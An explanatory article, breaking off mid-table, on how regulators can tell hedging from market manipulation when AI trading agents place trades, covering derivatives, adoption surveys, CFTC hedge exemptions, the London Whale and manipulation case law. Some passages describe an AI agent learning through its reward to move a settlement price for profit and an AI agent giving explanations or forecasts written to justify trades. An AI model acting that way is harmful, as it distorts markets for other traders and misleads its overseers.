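# Telling hedging from market manipulation when an AI agent does the trading

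## Derivatives, price impact and trading agents: the background

A hedge is a position someone takes to offset a loss they would suffer if a price changed. Market manipulation is, roughly, trading to push a price away from where ordinary supply and demand would have left it. The same order could serve either purpose. Suppose a large batch of contracts will pay out according to the closing price of a company's shares. Ten minutes before the stock exchange closes, a program buys 200,000 of the shares, and the price climbs from $50.00 to $50.40. The program might be trading for a bank that wants protection because it would lose money if the share rose, or for a fund that owns the contracts and wants a higher closing price to increase its payout.

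Courts and regulators usually tell hedging from manipulation by asking what the trader intended, and with human traders they can look for evidence of this in messages and testimony. Firms now leave more trading decisions to software that chooses its own strategy, so there may be no person who decided to move the price. It is then unclear which evidence separates a protective position from one built to move a price or influence an event.

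### Contracts, orders and exposure

The contracts in the example are derivatives, whose value depends on the price of something else. A futures contract commits two parties to a trade at a set price on a later date. A baker who buys wheat futures at $6 a bushel gains a dollar a bushel if wheat rises to $7, which makes up for more expensive flour. An option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to trade at a set price. A call option is the right to buy, so a call on a share with a set price of $50 is worth $3 at expiry if the share trades at $53, and nothing if it trades at $48.

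Before expiry, an option's value moves less than one for one with the share price. Its delta measures how much it moves, so an option with a delta of 0.5 gains about 50 cents when the share gains a dollar. Many derivatives end in cash settlement, where the parties exchange money instead of goods. Someone who bought a cash-settled future at $50.00 receives 40 cents a share if the settlement price, the official price used to calculate the payout, is $50.40.

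Shares and futures mostly trade through an order book, the exchange's list of unfilled bids and offers. If the book holds 10,000 shares on offer at $50.00 and another 10,000 at $50.05, a buyer who wants 20,000 at once takes both lots, and the price ends five cents higher. Those five cents are the buyer's price impact, the change in price that a trader's own orders cause. Impact can also build more slowly. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a report by the Dutch financial markets regulator AFM, describes how big institutional orders leave a pattern of steady buying, which other traders' programs can learn to detect so they can buy ahead of the remaining orders.

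Price impact is always an estimate because nobody can observe what the price would have been without the order. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, called it "notoriously hard to model", especially for thinly traded securities, in a 2023 article covered in The Trade's *Traders are turning to AI to manage market impact on large orders*. The 40 cents in the opening example is an assumption that an investigator would have to justify.

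The bank and the fund differ in net exposure, which is the amount a trader gains or loses across all its positions when the price moves by one unit. Suppose the bank has just sold a customer one-month call options on 400,000 shares, with a delta of 0.5. A one-dollar rise in the share price costs the bank about $200,000, as if it had promised to deliver 200,000 shares it did not own. Buying 200,000 shares brings its net exposure to zero. The fund holds cash-settled futures on 2 million shares, so it gains $2 million from a one-dollar rise, and buying the same 200,000 shares increases that gain to $2.2 million.

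Both firms pay about $50.20 a share on average, 20 cents above the starting price, so each loses roughly $40,000 to its own price impact. (For the fund, this assumes that the price falls back to $50.00 the next morning and that it can sell there.) The bank has no offsetting gain, so it would have preferred a smaller impact. The fund collects an extra 40 cents on 2 million shares, or $800,000, and comes out $760,000 ahead.

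The pattern holds more generally. Suppose the price rises in proportion to the size of the purchase, so that buying Q shares adds λQ to the price, where λ measures how thin the market is. If the price later falls back to where it started, the buyer loses λQ²/2 on the shares. A futures position on F shares gains λQF. Under these simple assumptions, the scheme is profitable whenever F is greater than Q/2, meaning the futures position is more than half the size of the purchase. Real markets are more complicated, and a trader who has to sell the shares again will push the price down by selling.

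The order records for the two purchases would look identical, so telling them apart requires knowing each firm's other positions. Even those positions don't establish why the fund bought the shares, since it may have wanted them for reasons unrelated to its futures.

### Three kinds of trading program

A trading agent is software that chooses and places trades without a person approving each one. Its activity falls within the wider EU legal category of algorithmic trading. MiFID II, the EU's main statute on financial markets, defines this as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026). ESMA's briefing of February 2026 lists five parameters: whether to place an order, its timing, its price, its quantity, and how to manage it afterwards. The list is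 useful for comparing programs, because two programs may both set all five parameters while the people behind them have decided very different things in advance.

The oldest kind of trading program follows fixed rules written by people. A broker's program might split a client's purchase into twenty parts and buy one part each minute, or stop buying when the price passes a ceiling. A person chooses the strategy and the formula behind every parameter, and the program does the calculations and trades quickly. Anyone who can read the code can see what the program will do in a given situation and can ask the author why any line is there.

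A second kind of program learns its strategy by reinforcement learning, which is trial-and-error training to increase a numerical reward, such as profit. The program tries an order in some market situation, receives a reward, and adjusts itself so that orders that earned high rewards become more likely in similar situations. After many rounds it has a policy, a mapping from market situations to orders, with the highest expected total reward, E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T], that training could reach. People choose the reward, the data the program receives, the orders it may place and the limits on its positions, but nobody writes the policy, which usually consists of a great many numerical weights rather than readable rules.

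The trading behaviour that training favours then depends heavily on the reward. If the reward is based on the cost of buying the shares, the opening order scores minus $40,000, and training will favour slower purchases with less price impact. If it is based on the value of the fund's whole account, including futures, the same order scores plus $760,000, and training will favour large purchases just before the close. In both cases, nobody gave the agent an instruction about the settlement price. The AFM gives a similar example, in which a program with shares to sell learns that placing buy orders first improves the price it gets.

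A program trained only on recorded prices cannot learn that its orders move prices, because the recorded prices stay the same whatever it does. To learn this, it needs a live market or a simulator in which prices respond to its orders.

The third kind is an agent built on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) defines AI agents as language models with access to outside tools, for instance to run code, use the internet or perform trades. A person gives the agent a goal in ordinary words ("keep our exposure to this share near zero"), connects an account, and sets whatever spending caps or approval steps seem wise. The model works out what the goal requires and chooses the contract, timing and size of each trade. It can also produce a written explanation of its choices, but that explanation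 may not report what drove the trade.

Some firms use such agents for only part of the trading process. The CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts, cites AlphaGPT, a system that the asset manager Man Group confirmed in mid-2025. AlphaGPT comes up with trading ideas, codes them and tests them on past data. The kinds of agent can also overlap, because a language-model agent can write a fixed-rule program and set it running. The resulting code is readable, but it has no human author who can explain it.

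### How far firms had gone by late 2026

Large institutions were using AI widely but rarely letting it trade unsupervised. The AFM wrote in April 2026 that fully autonomous trading by AI agents was "not widespread" and typically stayed subject to approvals designed by people. Fixed-rule programs, by contrast, have placed orders for decades without a person approving each one. The AFM's 2023 research found machine learning widespread in algorithmic trading, but much of it need not involve a program choosing its own strategy, since a learned forecast can feed a rule that a person wrote. Bagattini (2024), in slides for ESMA, described reinforcement learning as still rare in practice.

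The best numbers come from two surveys. In the third quarter of 2025, ESMA and national regulators collected 728 responses from EU financial firms, which reported 836 uses of AI, about half still in development. Ten were in algorithmic trading and three in high-frequency trading. Agents made up 17% of all uses, mostly for internal work, and firms classed 5% of uses as having the "human out of the loop". Mercer's *AI is boosting asset managers' investment operations* (2026) reports on a February 2026 survey of 131 asset managers. Of these, 5% gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades. That is six or seven firms, and fewer may have let AI trade, since the category includes recommendations. InvestmentNews' *Most asset managers are using AI* (2026) notes that, in the same survey, AI was common in research and idea generation but much rarer in trade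 execution.

Both figures are probably too low for the firms that matter most here. ESMA received 319 responses from Portugal and Malta but only eight from the Netherlands, even though several of Europe's biggest high-frequency traders are based in Amsterdam. GlobalCapital's *AI adoption soars as capital markets push to automate* also reports that Johannes Kramer, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, had the impression that firms often downplayed their use of AI in front-office trading.

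Accounts differ on how much banks rely on AI agents. According to the trade publication Finadium, the research firm Evident found that banks were overpromising on agents, and that even those that had launched agentic tools, such as BNY and Capital One, kept people involved at every step. One executive told Evident that it was difficult to understand why agents act as they do. By July 2026, major US banks had begun to give agents real jobs, some of them in trading and treasury departments, according to *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026). However, an agent with a job in a trading department may not place orders.

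Traders themselves thought agentic trading was still distant. In November, St. Clair (2026) reported in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* that traders expected to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders have a stake in that view, and neither reason has much to do with whether software can trade. A week later, Lyudvig (2026) reported in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* that nearly half of surveyed firms had generative AI in production.

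Some smaller traders had gone further. Brian Kelly closed a cryptocurrency hedge fund in early 2025 and rebuilt the business as Bracket22, which has four AI agents and no employees. It trades Kelly's own money. One agent tests strategies, another reads technical signals, a third argues against the investment case and a fourth coordinates the rest. Kelly still makes the final decision, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, and has published no returns.

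Retail brokers have opened their customers' accounts to AI agents. In June 2026, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase began letting assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude trade in users' accounts within limits the user sets, according to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026). Robinhood, a US broker with about 14 million active users, followed in July and drew at least 50,000 people within a month, according to Adoni's *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (2026). Robinhood customers can limit how much money an agent can access and disconnect it immediately. The agent previews orders "when appropriate", so some trades may go through without anyone reviewing them first.

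One such account is unlikely to move a settlement price in a busy market, but it might in a thin one. Adoni also describes public contests in which leading models traded real money. Most lost money and traded too much, and the models made very different decisions under the same instructions. This variability makes it harder to learn an agent's purpose by running it again.

### Who can act

Several bodies police these markets, with different powers:

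- The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates US futures and most other US derivatives, caps speculative holdings through position limits (which a position that meets its legal definition of a hedge may exceed), and brings civil cases that can end in fines and trading bans.
- The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates US markets in shares, bonds and options on shares, and also brings civil cases.
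- The US Department of Justice prosecutes manipulation and spoofing (bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the order is filled) as crimes, and can seek prison sentences.
- Exchanges write rules for their own markets, monitor the orders on them, including cancelled ones, and can fine or suspend traders.
- The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) regulates India's share and share-derivative markets, and can bar a firm from trading and impound its gains by its own order.
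- In the EU, national authorities such as the AFM supervise trading firms and punish abuse, while ESMA issues guidance to keep their practice consistent, as ESMA (2026) did for algorithmic trading in February.

An exchange can usually see only the trading on its own market. If the shares in the opening example trade on one exchange and the futures on another, the first will have a record of a large purchase and the second a record of a large position. The order will not look suspicious until someone combines the two records.

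## What counts as a hedge: the CFTC's exemption since 1936

US commodity law requires some traders to compare those two records. A firm that wants to exceed the CFTC's position limits because it is hedging has to show what it is hedging. The exemption for hedging dates from 1936, and Congress, regulators and trading firms have argued over much of its wording since, so it is a good place to look for a workable test of a hedge.

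The limits are tightest in the spot month, the last days or weeks before a contract expires. A trader who holds enough expiring wheat contracts can demand more wheat than the delivery warehouses contain, then charge the sellers a high price to release them from their contracts. According to the CFTC's *Position Limits for Derivatives* (2021), federal limits apply to futures on 25 physical commodities, with spot-month caps at or below 25% of the estimated deliverable supply. Nine farm contracts also have caps outside the spot month. Each of these caps is 10% of the first 50,000 contracts outstanding plus 2.5% of the rest, so a market with 400,000 contracts outstanding would have a cap of 13,750 (5,000 + 8,750).

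A trader's intent is irrelevant to whether it has broken a position limit, according to the Futures Industry Association's briefing *Little News is Good News* (2026). In October 2025, for example, the exchange operator CME fined a retail trader $20,000 for exceeding a limit during a single day, although the trader had made no profit from it. Traders may hold more than the limit only if they qualify for an exemption, and the main exemption is for bona fide hedges.

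### From grain stocks to swap dealers

The Commodity Exchange Act of 1936 gave the CFTC's predecessor the power to limit speculative positions and exempted hedgers from those limits. The original test for hedging was mostly a comparison of quantities. A grain dealer could sell futures up to the quantity of grain it owned or had agreed to buy, and buy futures up to the quantity it had agreed to sell.

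In 1974 Congress created the CFTC and told it to write its own definition of hedging, covering businesses' anticipated needs as well as their existing commitments. The agency adopted that definition, Regulation 1.3(z), in 1977. Under the wording in USLegal's *Bona Fide Hedging Transactions and Positions Law and Legal Definition*, hedging positions "normally represent a substitute" for later trades in the physical market. They had to be economically appropriate to reducing the risks of a commercial enterprise and arise from a possible change in the value of something the firm owned, owed or provided.

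The 1977 regulation also required that the purpose of a firm's position be to offset price risks incidental to its physical business, and that the firm build and unwind the position in an orderly manner.

The word "normally" left room for hedges with no physical trade behind them. In 1991 J. Aron, a subsidiary of Goldman Sachs, wanted to sell a pension fund a swap (a private contract between two parties) that would pay the fund if an index of commodity prices rose, and planned to buy futures to offset that risk. J. Aron had no grain to buy or sell, but it would owe the fund money if grain became more expensive, and the CFTC accepted this as a real risk that the futures would offset. Other dealers and some index funds later obtained similar relief for "risk management".

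In 2009 a US Senate subcommittee reported that exemptions and waivers allowed six index traders to hold a total of about 130,000 Chicago wheat contracts. Under the ordinary limit of 6,500 each, they could have held only 39,000.

### Dodd-Frank, a lost court case and the 2021 rule

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 dropped "normally" for physical commodities, so a futures position had to stand in for a physical trade every time to count as a hedge. Futures that a dealer used to cover a swap could still qualify, but only if the dealer's customer was hedging a commercial risk of its own. Congress also told the CFTC to set limits on more commodities, and on swaps that closely matched the futures.

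In 2011 the CFTC issued a rule with a hedging definition close to today's, which appears in LegalFix's *Bona fide hedging and other exemptions for Referenced Contracts*. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), which represents dealers, challenged the rule in court, and in September 2012 a federal judge in Washington vacated nearly all of it.

The ruling in *ISDA v. CFTC* concerned whether the CFTC had to find limits necessary before imposing them, not what counts as a hedge. The amended statute said the CFTC "shall" set limits "as appropriate", in accordance with the standards of an older provision about limits that the agency "finds are necessary". The CFTC had read this as an order to impose limits without first finding them necessary. The judge held that the statute was ambiguous on that point and told the agency to use its expertise to resolve the ambiguity. As a result,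 the 1977 definition of a hedge and the dealers' exemptions stayed in force for over eight more years.

The agency tried again in November 2013, when commissioners voted 3–1 to propose limits on 28 commodities, as Energy Risk's *CFTC proposes 'unassailable' position limits rule* reported. In 2016 it added to the proposal a process for exchanges to recognise unusual hedges, described in Markets Media's *CFTC Approves Supplement to Position Limits Proposal* (2016), and then proposed the whole package again for 25 commodities. None became final, and in 2020 the CFTC withdrew them all and started over.

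The CFTC published the current rule in January 2021. It conceded that it had to find limits necessary before setting them, and it found them necessary for 25 contracts because the contracts are important to the physical markets and the commodities are important to the economy. The rule ended the risk-management exemptions from January 1, 2023. It also removed the 1977 conditions concerning purpose and orderly trading, partly because the CFTC reasoned that other laws already dealt with disorderly trading. Those were arguably the two most useful conditions in the old definition for an overseer trying to tell a hedge from a manipulation.

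Little changed in 2025 or 2026. As of August 2026, eCFR's *Limits on Positions* (2026), the government's online copy of the regulation, still had the 2021 version of the definition. In July 2025, CFTC staff extended relief that makes it easier for a company to avoid adding a subsidiary's positions to its own. Seward & Kissel's *CFTC Releases Spring 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary, covers plans for prediction markets and digital assets but does not mention position limits.

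The rules may still change. *CFTC Chair Signals Deregulatory Shift* (Hagstrom, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Michael Selig, the CFTC's chairman and then its only commissioner, named hedging rules and position limits among the burdens farmers had faced since Dodd-Frank. The UK planned to have exchanges set position limits from July 2026, and to add an exemption for financial firms that pass a customer's hedge through to the market.

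### The present definition

A position must now meet three conditions together:

- **Temporary substitute.** The position stands in for a trade that the firm has made or will make later in a "physical marketing channel". A merchant who will sell wheat in March can sell March futures today. A pension fund that buys oil futures because it fears inflation fails, since it will never buy the oil.
- **Economically appropriate.** The position reduces price risk in running a commercial enterprise. The 1977 wording covered "risks" in general, but the CFTC now counts only price risk. A utility worried about a pipeline failure could not hedge the failure as such, although it could take the danger into account when estimating what it might have to pay for gas.
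- **Change in value.** The risk arises from a possible change in the value of assets, liabilities or services that the firm has or anticipates having.

The definition sets no minimum for how closely the futures must track the exposure. It also excludes many positions that are hedges in the ordinary sense. For example, the bank that bought 200,000 shares to cover its call options brought its net exposure to zero, but its purchase falls outside the definition because shares are not a physical commodity and the bank had no physical trade to replace.

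A commodity dealer can qualify for the exemption only through a pass-through swap. If a flour mill hedges by buying a wheat swap from a bank, the bank may treat the futures it buys to offset that swap as a bona fide hedge. The mill must state in writing that its side of the swap qualifies, and the bank may rely on that statement unless it has information that would make a reasonable person doubt it. According to the FIA, the CFTC refused to let dealers assume that any commercial customer was hedging.

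The regulation also lists eleven kinds of hedge that qualify in advance. In the table, a long position gains when the price rises, and a short position gains when it falls.

| What the firm is exposed to | Position allowed | Main cap or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Stock it owns and purchases at fixed prices | Short | No more than the stock plus the purchases |
| Sales at fixed prices | Long | No more than the quantity sold |
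| Matching purchases and sales at prices not yet fixed | Long and short | No more than the quantity both bought and sold |
| Expected output it has not yet sold | Short | No more than the unsold output |
| Expected needs it has not yet bought | Long | No more than the unfilled needs |
| Expected merchandising | Long or short | Twelve months' purchases or sales; established merchants only |
| Goods it sells on an owner's behalf | Long or short | Needs a contract with the owner |
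| Expected mineral royalties | Short | Royalties must come from producing that commodity |
| Payments under a service contract | Long or short | Contract must relate to producing, processing, using or moving the commodity |
| Options on the physical commodity | Long or short | No more than the equivalent number of futures |
| A different but related commodity | As above | The two prices must be "substantially related" |

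A firm with a listed hedge does not need the CFTC's approval to exceed the federal limit. Exchanges also set their own limits, which may be lower, and the firm must apply to the exchange before exceeding those.

A firm with some other kind of hedge can apply to the CFTC or to an exchange. It has to describe the position, explain the strategy, state the largest position it wants and disclose its dealings in the physical commodity and in swaps. If an exchange approves, the federal exemption stands unless the CFTC objects within ten business days. A firm with a sudden, unforeseen need can trade first and apply within five business days. The CFTC can revoke its recognition later, and firms that go through an exchange must reapply at least once a year.

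### Where a grain merchant's hedge stops

Suppose a merchant has 8 million bushels of wheat in storage, has agreed to buy another 3 million at a fixed price, and has agreed to sell 1 million at a fixed price. If the price of wheat falls, the merchant loses money on the remaining 10 million bushels. A Chicago wheat contract covers 5,000 bushels, so the merchant can offset that loss by selling 2,000 contracts.

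If C is the merchant's physical position in bushels, H is the number of bushels it has sold in futures, and the price changes by Δp, its overall gain is

(C − H) × Δp.

If the price falls 50 cents a bushel, a merchant that has sold 1,000 contracts loses $2.5 million, because half its wheat is unhedged. With 2,000 contracts sold, it breaks even. With 3,500 sold, it makes $3.75 million, because it has sold 7.5 million bushels more than it needed to. Past 2,000 contracts, the position stops being a hedge, because the merchant profits when the price falls. The 1,500 surplus contracts alone would exceed a speculative limit of 1,200.

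The figure of 2,000 contracts assumes that the merchant subtracts the wheat it has already sold. If it ignored those sales, the listed hedge for stock and purchases would permit 11 million bushels, or 2,200 contracts. The CFTC expects most firms to subtract such sales. A firm may count the gross amount only if that is consistent with its past practice and it isn't doing so to evade the limits. An agent that switched each morning to whichever method allowed the larger position would not qualify to count the gross amount.

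The number of contracts that count as a hedge can also change without any futures trade. If the merchant sells 4 million bushels from storage, its physical position falls to 6 million, and only 1,200 of its 2,000 contracts are still a hedge. An agent with access to the futures account but not the warehouse records could not detect this change.

Real hedges match the risk less exactly than this one, since the merchant's local wheat price won't move exactly with the Chicago price. The exchange may make the merchant give up the excess position in the last five trading days. The eCFR lists questions for exchanges to consider when deciding this, including whether a firm selling futures has wheat ready to deliver and whether delivery would be the firm's best way to sell it.

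### The dispute over anticipated trades and dealers

Wheat in a warehouse is easy to verify. The disagreement over what counts as a hedge is mostly about exposures from transactions that are only planned, and about dealers whose exposure comes from someone else's speculative trade.

Commercial firms argue that their risk starts before they sign a contract. A farmer who has planted a crop already stands to lose from a lower price, and a merchant with regular customers knows it will have to buy grain next year. If the law doesn't count trades that offset these risks as hedges, the firms with the most reason to use the market have to stay exposed. Duke Energy complained that the CFTC had written five definitions of hedging into its Dodd-Frank rules, and that the one proposed for position limits was the narrowest.

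The 2021 rule gave these firms much of what they wanted. It removed a twelve-month cap on hedges of expected output and needs, and recognised hedges of expected merchandising for the first time.

Merchandising is the hardest case because a merchant expects both to buy and to sell. A farmer's expected crop justifies only a short position, and anyone can check the size of that position against the acreage. But if a merchant handles 120 million bushels a year, its expected purchases could in principle support a long position of 24,000 contracts, and its expected sales a short position of the same size. The merchant could therefore choose whichever position matched its price forecast and call it a hedge.

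The CFTC responded by requiring the merchant to have a demonstrated history of buying and selling the commodity, and to take the position "solely for purposes related to its merchandising business". This makes purpose matter again for the listed hedge where size reveals the least. The safeguard is sensible, but it relies on evidence of what the merchant was planning, which is the evidence most likely to be missing when software does the planning.

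Dealers and their critics disagree about whether the exemption should depend on the dealer's risk or the customer's. Suppose a bank sells two identical wheat swaps, one to a flour mill and one to a pension fund, and buys 10,000 futures to cover each. The bank's net exposure is zero in both cases, but since 2023 only the futures that cover the mill's swap have been exempt. Dealers see this as arbitrary because both sets of futures offset a real liability. Critics reply that the pension fund is speculating, and that exempting its dealer would let the fund hold a position through the bank that it could not hold directly.

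I find the critics' logic stronger on this point, if the aim is to limit speculation.

The harm from extending the exemption to dealers is less certain, since the economists Scott Irwin and Dwight Sanders found little evidence that index investors drove up commodity prices in the 2000s.

The two camps also disagreed about who should decide. In April 2020, while the CFTC was taking comments on its proposal, the price of US crude oil futures fell below zero. The campaign group Better Markets blamed automated trading and a lack of "meaningful position limits", among other things. The Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy thought the episode showed the danger of deferring to exchanges. Suncor, an oil company, concluded instead that exchanges had the expertise to manage an expiring contract. Two investment firms, AQR and Skylar, added that financial traders supply the buyers and sellers that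 hedgers need. The CFTC went ahead with its exchange-based process while continuing to study what had happened.

### A "portfolio hedge" that lost $6 billion

The London Whale trades show what can happen when traders don't have to specify the exposure they are hedging. In 2012 JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives traded from London. These contracts work like insurance against companies defaulting on their debts. The bank described the trades as a hedge for its overall portfolio, and in April 2012 its finance chief told analysts that they were consistent with upcoming restrictions on banks' trading.

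JPMorgan lent to companies and owned their bonds, so it would lose money if many of them defaulted. Buying default insurance would have hedged that risk. But by early 2012 its London traders had sold so much insurance on financially strong companies that the position, on balance, added to the bank's credit risk. Its net size grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in three months. A Senate subcommittee that investigated the losses found that the bank had not documented which assets it was hedging, or tested how well the hedge worked.

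The CFTC's exemption did not apply to these trades, because federal position limits cover only physical commodities. Even if it had applied, the trades would not have qualified, because there was no physical transaction behind them. Without an agreed figure for C in the merchant's calculation, (C − H) × Δp, nobody could say at what size H became too large. The traders could defend almost any position as protection against some scenario, and their book did contain insurance on weaker companies that would have paid out in a wave of defaults.

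The Volcker Rule, the part of Dodd-Frank that bars banks from most trading for their own profit, has a hedging test better suited to this problem. Under the version that regulators adopted in December 2013, a bank's hedge had to demonstrably reduce one or more "specific, identifiable" risks. The bank had to analyse how closely the hedge and the exposure moved together, adjust the hedge as they changed, and hedge any significant new risks it created. When one trading desk hedged another's positions, it had to record the risk and the strategy at the time of the trade. The bank also could not pay its traders in a way that rewarded forbidden speculation.

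JPMorgan's portfolio would probably have failed the test on its missing documents alone. Regulators loosened the test in 2019. Banks no longer had to show that a hedge reduced risk or analyse correlation, though they still had to design it around specific risks. Those measurements had been costly for banks, but without them an overseer relies more on the bank's own account of what the hedge was for.

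Calling its trades hedges did not protect JPMorgan from manipulation law either. In October 2013 the bank paid the CFTC $100 million over its sales of one credit index on the last day of February 2012. It admitted that its traders had acted recklessly, which is a lower standard than intending to move the price.

### What the exemption leaves out, and what an agent would have to record

The exemption mainly depends on whether a position matches an exposure. This offers some protection against manipulation, because a merchant who has sold 2,000 contracts against 10 million bushels gains nothing overall from a lower price, at least on the positions counted.

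Suppose the merchant has also promised to buy wheat from farmers at Friday's settlement price. If its agent sells all 2,000 contracts in the last two minutes of Friday's trading, it may push down the price the merchant pays the farmers. The futures still match the wheat in storage, so they still qualify as a hedge by size. The three-part definition doesn't cover when, how quickly, or why the agent sold them.

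Before granting an exemption, an exchange must consider whether the firm could build and unwind the position in an orderly way. The exchange makes this judgement about size in advance, so it doesn't establish how the firm trades afterwards. Under the explicit terms of the eCFR, the limits and their exemptions do not change the law on manipulation.

The record-keeping duties are the same whether a person or a program places the trades. A firm that uses an exemption must keep complete records of it, including the related physical, futures, options and swap positions, and must produce them when the CFTC calls for them. For a firm whose agent does the hedging, that would mean keeping at least the following:

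- The firm's stock, fixed-price purchases and fixed-price sales at the time of each futures order, with the agent's calculation of how much remained to hedge.
- The kind of hedge the agent was relying on, and the exchange's approval, with its maximum size and expiry date.
- Any forecast of output, needs or merchandising, saved when the agent made it. A language model can write a plausible forecast to suit a position it already holds, so one produced later is worth little.
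- Written statements from customers whose swaps the firm is passing through, which it must keep for at least two years after the swap expires.
- Positions in other accounts that the firm controls or owns at least 10% of, since these usually count towards the same limit.

Under the last item, anyone who controls several accounts with "substantially identical trading strategies" must add their positions together, even where an exemption would otherwise let the firm count them separately. A firm that ran copies of one agent in five accounts might therefore have a single position limit for all five.

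Firms also need a system that stops the agent before it exceeds its limits. In September 2024 the CFTC fined a commodity dealer $1.5 million for exceeding limits on natural gas contracts. According to the FIA, the agency found the dealer had no adequate way to warn its managers when it was relying on an exemption that didn't apply. A year later, the exchange ICE fined a trading firm $20,000 for exceeding its hedge exemption during the trading day, so checking an agent's positions only at the close would not be enough.

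## What counts as manipulation: artificial prices and the intent to cause them

The merchant whose agent sells 2,000 wheat contracts in the last two minutes of Friday's trading may have a valid hedge and still face a manipulation case. The Commodity Exchange Act forbids manipulating the price of a commodity or a future, or attempting to, but Congress never defined the word, so the CFTC and the courts have worked out a definition case by case. The CFTC's *Prohibition on the Employment, or Attempted Employment, of Manipulative and Deceptive Devices* (2011) restates the test that the agency had used since the 1980s. It has to prove four things:

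1. The accused had the ability to influence market prices.
2. The accused specifically intended to bring about a price that did not reflect legitimate forces of supply and demand.
3. An artificial price existed.
4. The accused caused it.

In a civil case, the CFTC has to show that each of these elements is more likely than not. To prove attempted manipulation, it has to show only the intent and some act to further it.

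### The four elements

The oldest manipulations depended on control of the goods. In a squeeze, a trader holds more expiring contracts than the sellers can deliver on. Spot-month position limits guard against this. In a corner, the trader also owns the whole available supply of the commodity.

The Eighth Circuit's *Cargill, Incorporated v. Hardin* (1971) concerned a squeeze in Chicago wheat futures that stopped trading on May 21, 1963. Cargill, a grain company, held contracts to buy nearly two million bushels, about as much as a speculator was allowed to hold. Chicago had little deliverable wheat that Cargill did not own, and sellers who could not deliver had to buy back their contracts at the price Cargill set. The court upheld the finding of manipulation.

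Cases like this led some defendants to argue that a manipulator must control the market. The Second Circuit rejected that view in *DiPlacido v. CFTC* (2009). Control may be necessary for a corner or a squeeze, but a trader who moves a price through well-timed orders needs only enough of them to move it. The first element, the ability to influence the price, is therefore easy to satisfy in a thin market, where almost any large trader has it.

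The second thing to prove is that the price was artificial. In *Cargill*, the judges asked whether the price reflected the basic forces of supply and demand. They compared it with prices in earlier years and in other markets, and with the price of the next wheat contract to expire. A high price was not enough, since a poor harvest also raises prices.

The CFTC took a different approach in *In re Indiana Farm Bureau* (1982), which concerned a farmers' cooperative that held corn futures when the price jumped on the last day of trading in July 1973. The agency looked at the forces behind the price instead of its level. If all of them are legitimate market forces, the price is not artificial, however unusual it looks. An investigator following this approach has to decide which forces are legitimate and can't do that from past prices alone.

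Causation is often disputed because many things move a price at once. Cargill blamed the sellers for waiting too long to bring wheat to Chicago. Another appeals court's 1962 decision in *Volkart Brothers v. Freeman* gave this argument some support, because it put much of the responsibility on sellers who failed to prepare for delivery. The Eighth Circuit did not accept the argument as a defence. However, the Secretary of Agriculture had already suspended the penalties, partly because Cargill seemed to have relied on *Volkart*.

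Specific intent is the hardest element to prove. In *Indiana Farm Bureau*, the CFTC required that the accused act with the "purpose or conscious object" of causing a price that legitimate supply and demand would not have produced. Neither knowing that a trade will move the price nor wanting the best price available meets that standard. The agency cleared Indiana Farm Bureau, a cooperative that had sold its futures at high prices during a shortage it had not set out to create.

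A later case shows that the trader must have intended to move the specific price at issue. According to Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Adopts Specific Intent Standard to Dismiss Natural Gas Market Manipulation*, the pipeline company ETP allegedly sold gas cheaply in Houston to push down a local price index, then bought a larger quantity at the lower price and gained on swaps that paid out if Houston gas fell relative to the main US futures contract. People who had traded that futures contract sued and lost, because their complaint described a plan to move the Houston price, and ETP at most foresaw any effect on the futures.

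### DiPlacido's two minutes

In 1998 the New York Mercantile Exchange calculated the settlement price of its electricity futures from trades in the last two minutes of the day. The Department of Justice's *DiPlacido v. CFTC*, a brief to the Supreme Court, describes how Anthony DiPlacido, a floor broker on the exchange, and two traders at the energy company Avista used those minutes on four occasions to move the settlement price. To push it up, he bid more than other traders were asking, and to push it down, he offered to sell for less than others were bidding. If the lowest asking price was $30.00, for instance, he might bid $30.50.

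These were uneconomic trades, which lose money by themselves and make sense only because of their effect on another position. CFTC (2003), announcing a settlement with an Avista executive, reports that Avista also held privately negotiated options whose payout depended on the daily settlement price of the same futures. As with the fund in the opening example, the gain on that position could exceed the loss on the trades.

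On the days in question, DiPlacido's trades in the closing two minutes averaged 14% of a full day's volume. Other traders testified about the bids and offers, and an expert testified that artificial prices were a likely result. Investigators had recordings of DiPlacido and the Avista traders planning the trades. DiPlacido had told an assistant to use the code words "don't be shy" instead of openly ordering purchases at the worst price, and the court inferred from this that DiPlacido knew the conduct was wrong. The CFTC imposed a $1 million penalty, which the court cut to $680,000 because the agency had punished the same conduct twice.

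DiPlacido objected that the CFTC had collapsed the four elements of manipulation into one. If paying too much is enough to show ability, intent, artificiality and causation, then a hedger who overpays in a hurry counts as a manipulator. The Department of Justice replied that the intent requirement protects lawful hedgers because they do not intend to distort prices. That is legally correct, but it helps a hedger only if the evidence can distinguish hedging from an attempt to distort prices. The court stressed that the finding of intent rested on the tapes and DiPlacido's unconvincing denials as well as on the bids. Without such tapes and denials, a merchant's agent that sold too cheaply at the close would be harder to classify. It might have been trying to lower the settlement price, or have discovered at 1:58 that it was 2,000 contracts short of its hedge.

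### Fraud, recklessness and the 2011 rules

DiPlacido's was a rare defeat for a defendant. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, pointed out in 2010 that the agency had won only one contested manipulation case in 35 years. The Air Transport Association, whose members buy a great deal of fuel, told the agency that the old standard had proved "remarkably difficult to enforce". In the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress gave the CFTC a second power modelled on securities law. Two rules took effect in August 2011:

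| | Rule 180.1 | Rule 180.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct covered | Fraud and manipulation that works by fraud | Manipulation without fraud |
| State of mind | Intent or recklessness | Specific intent |
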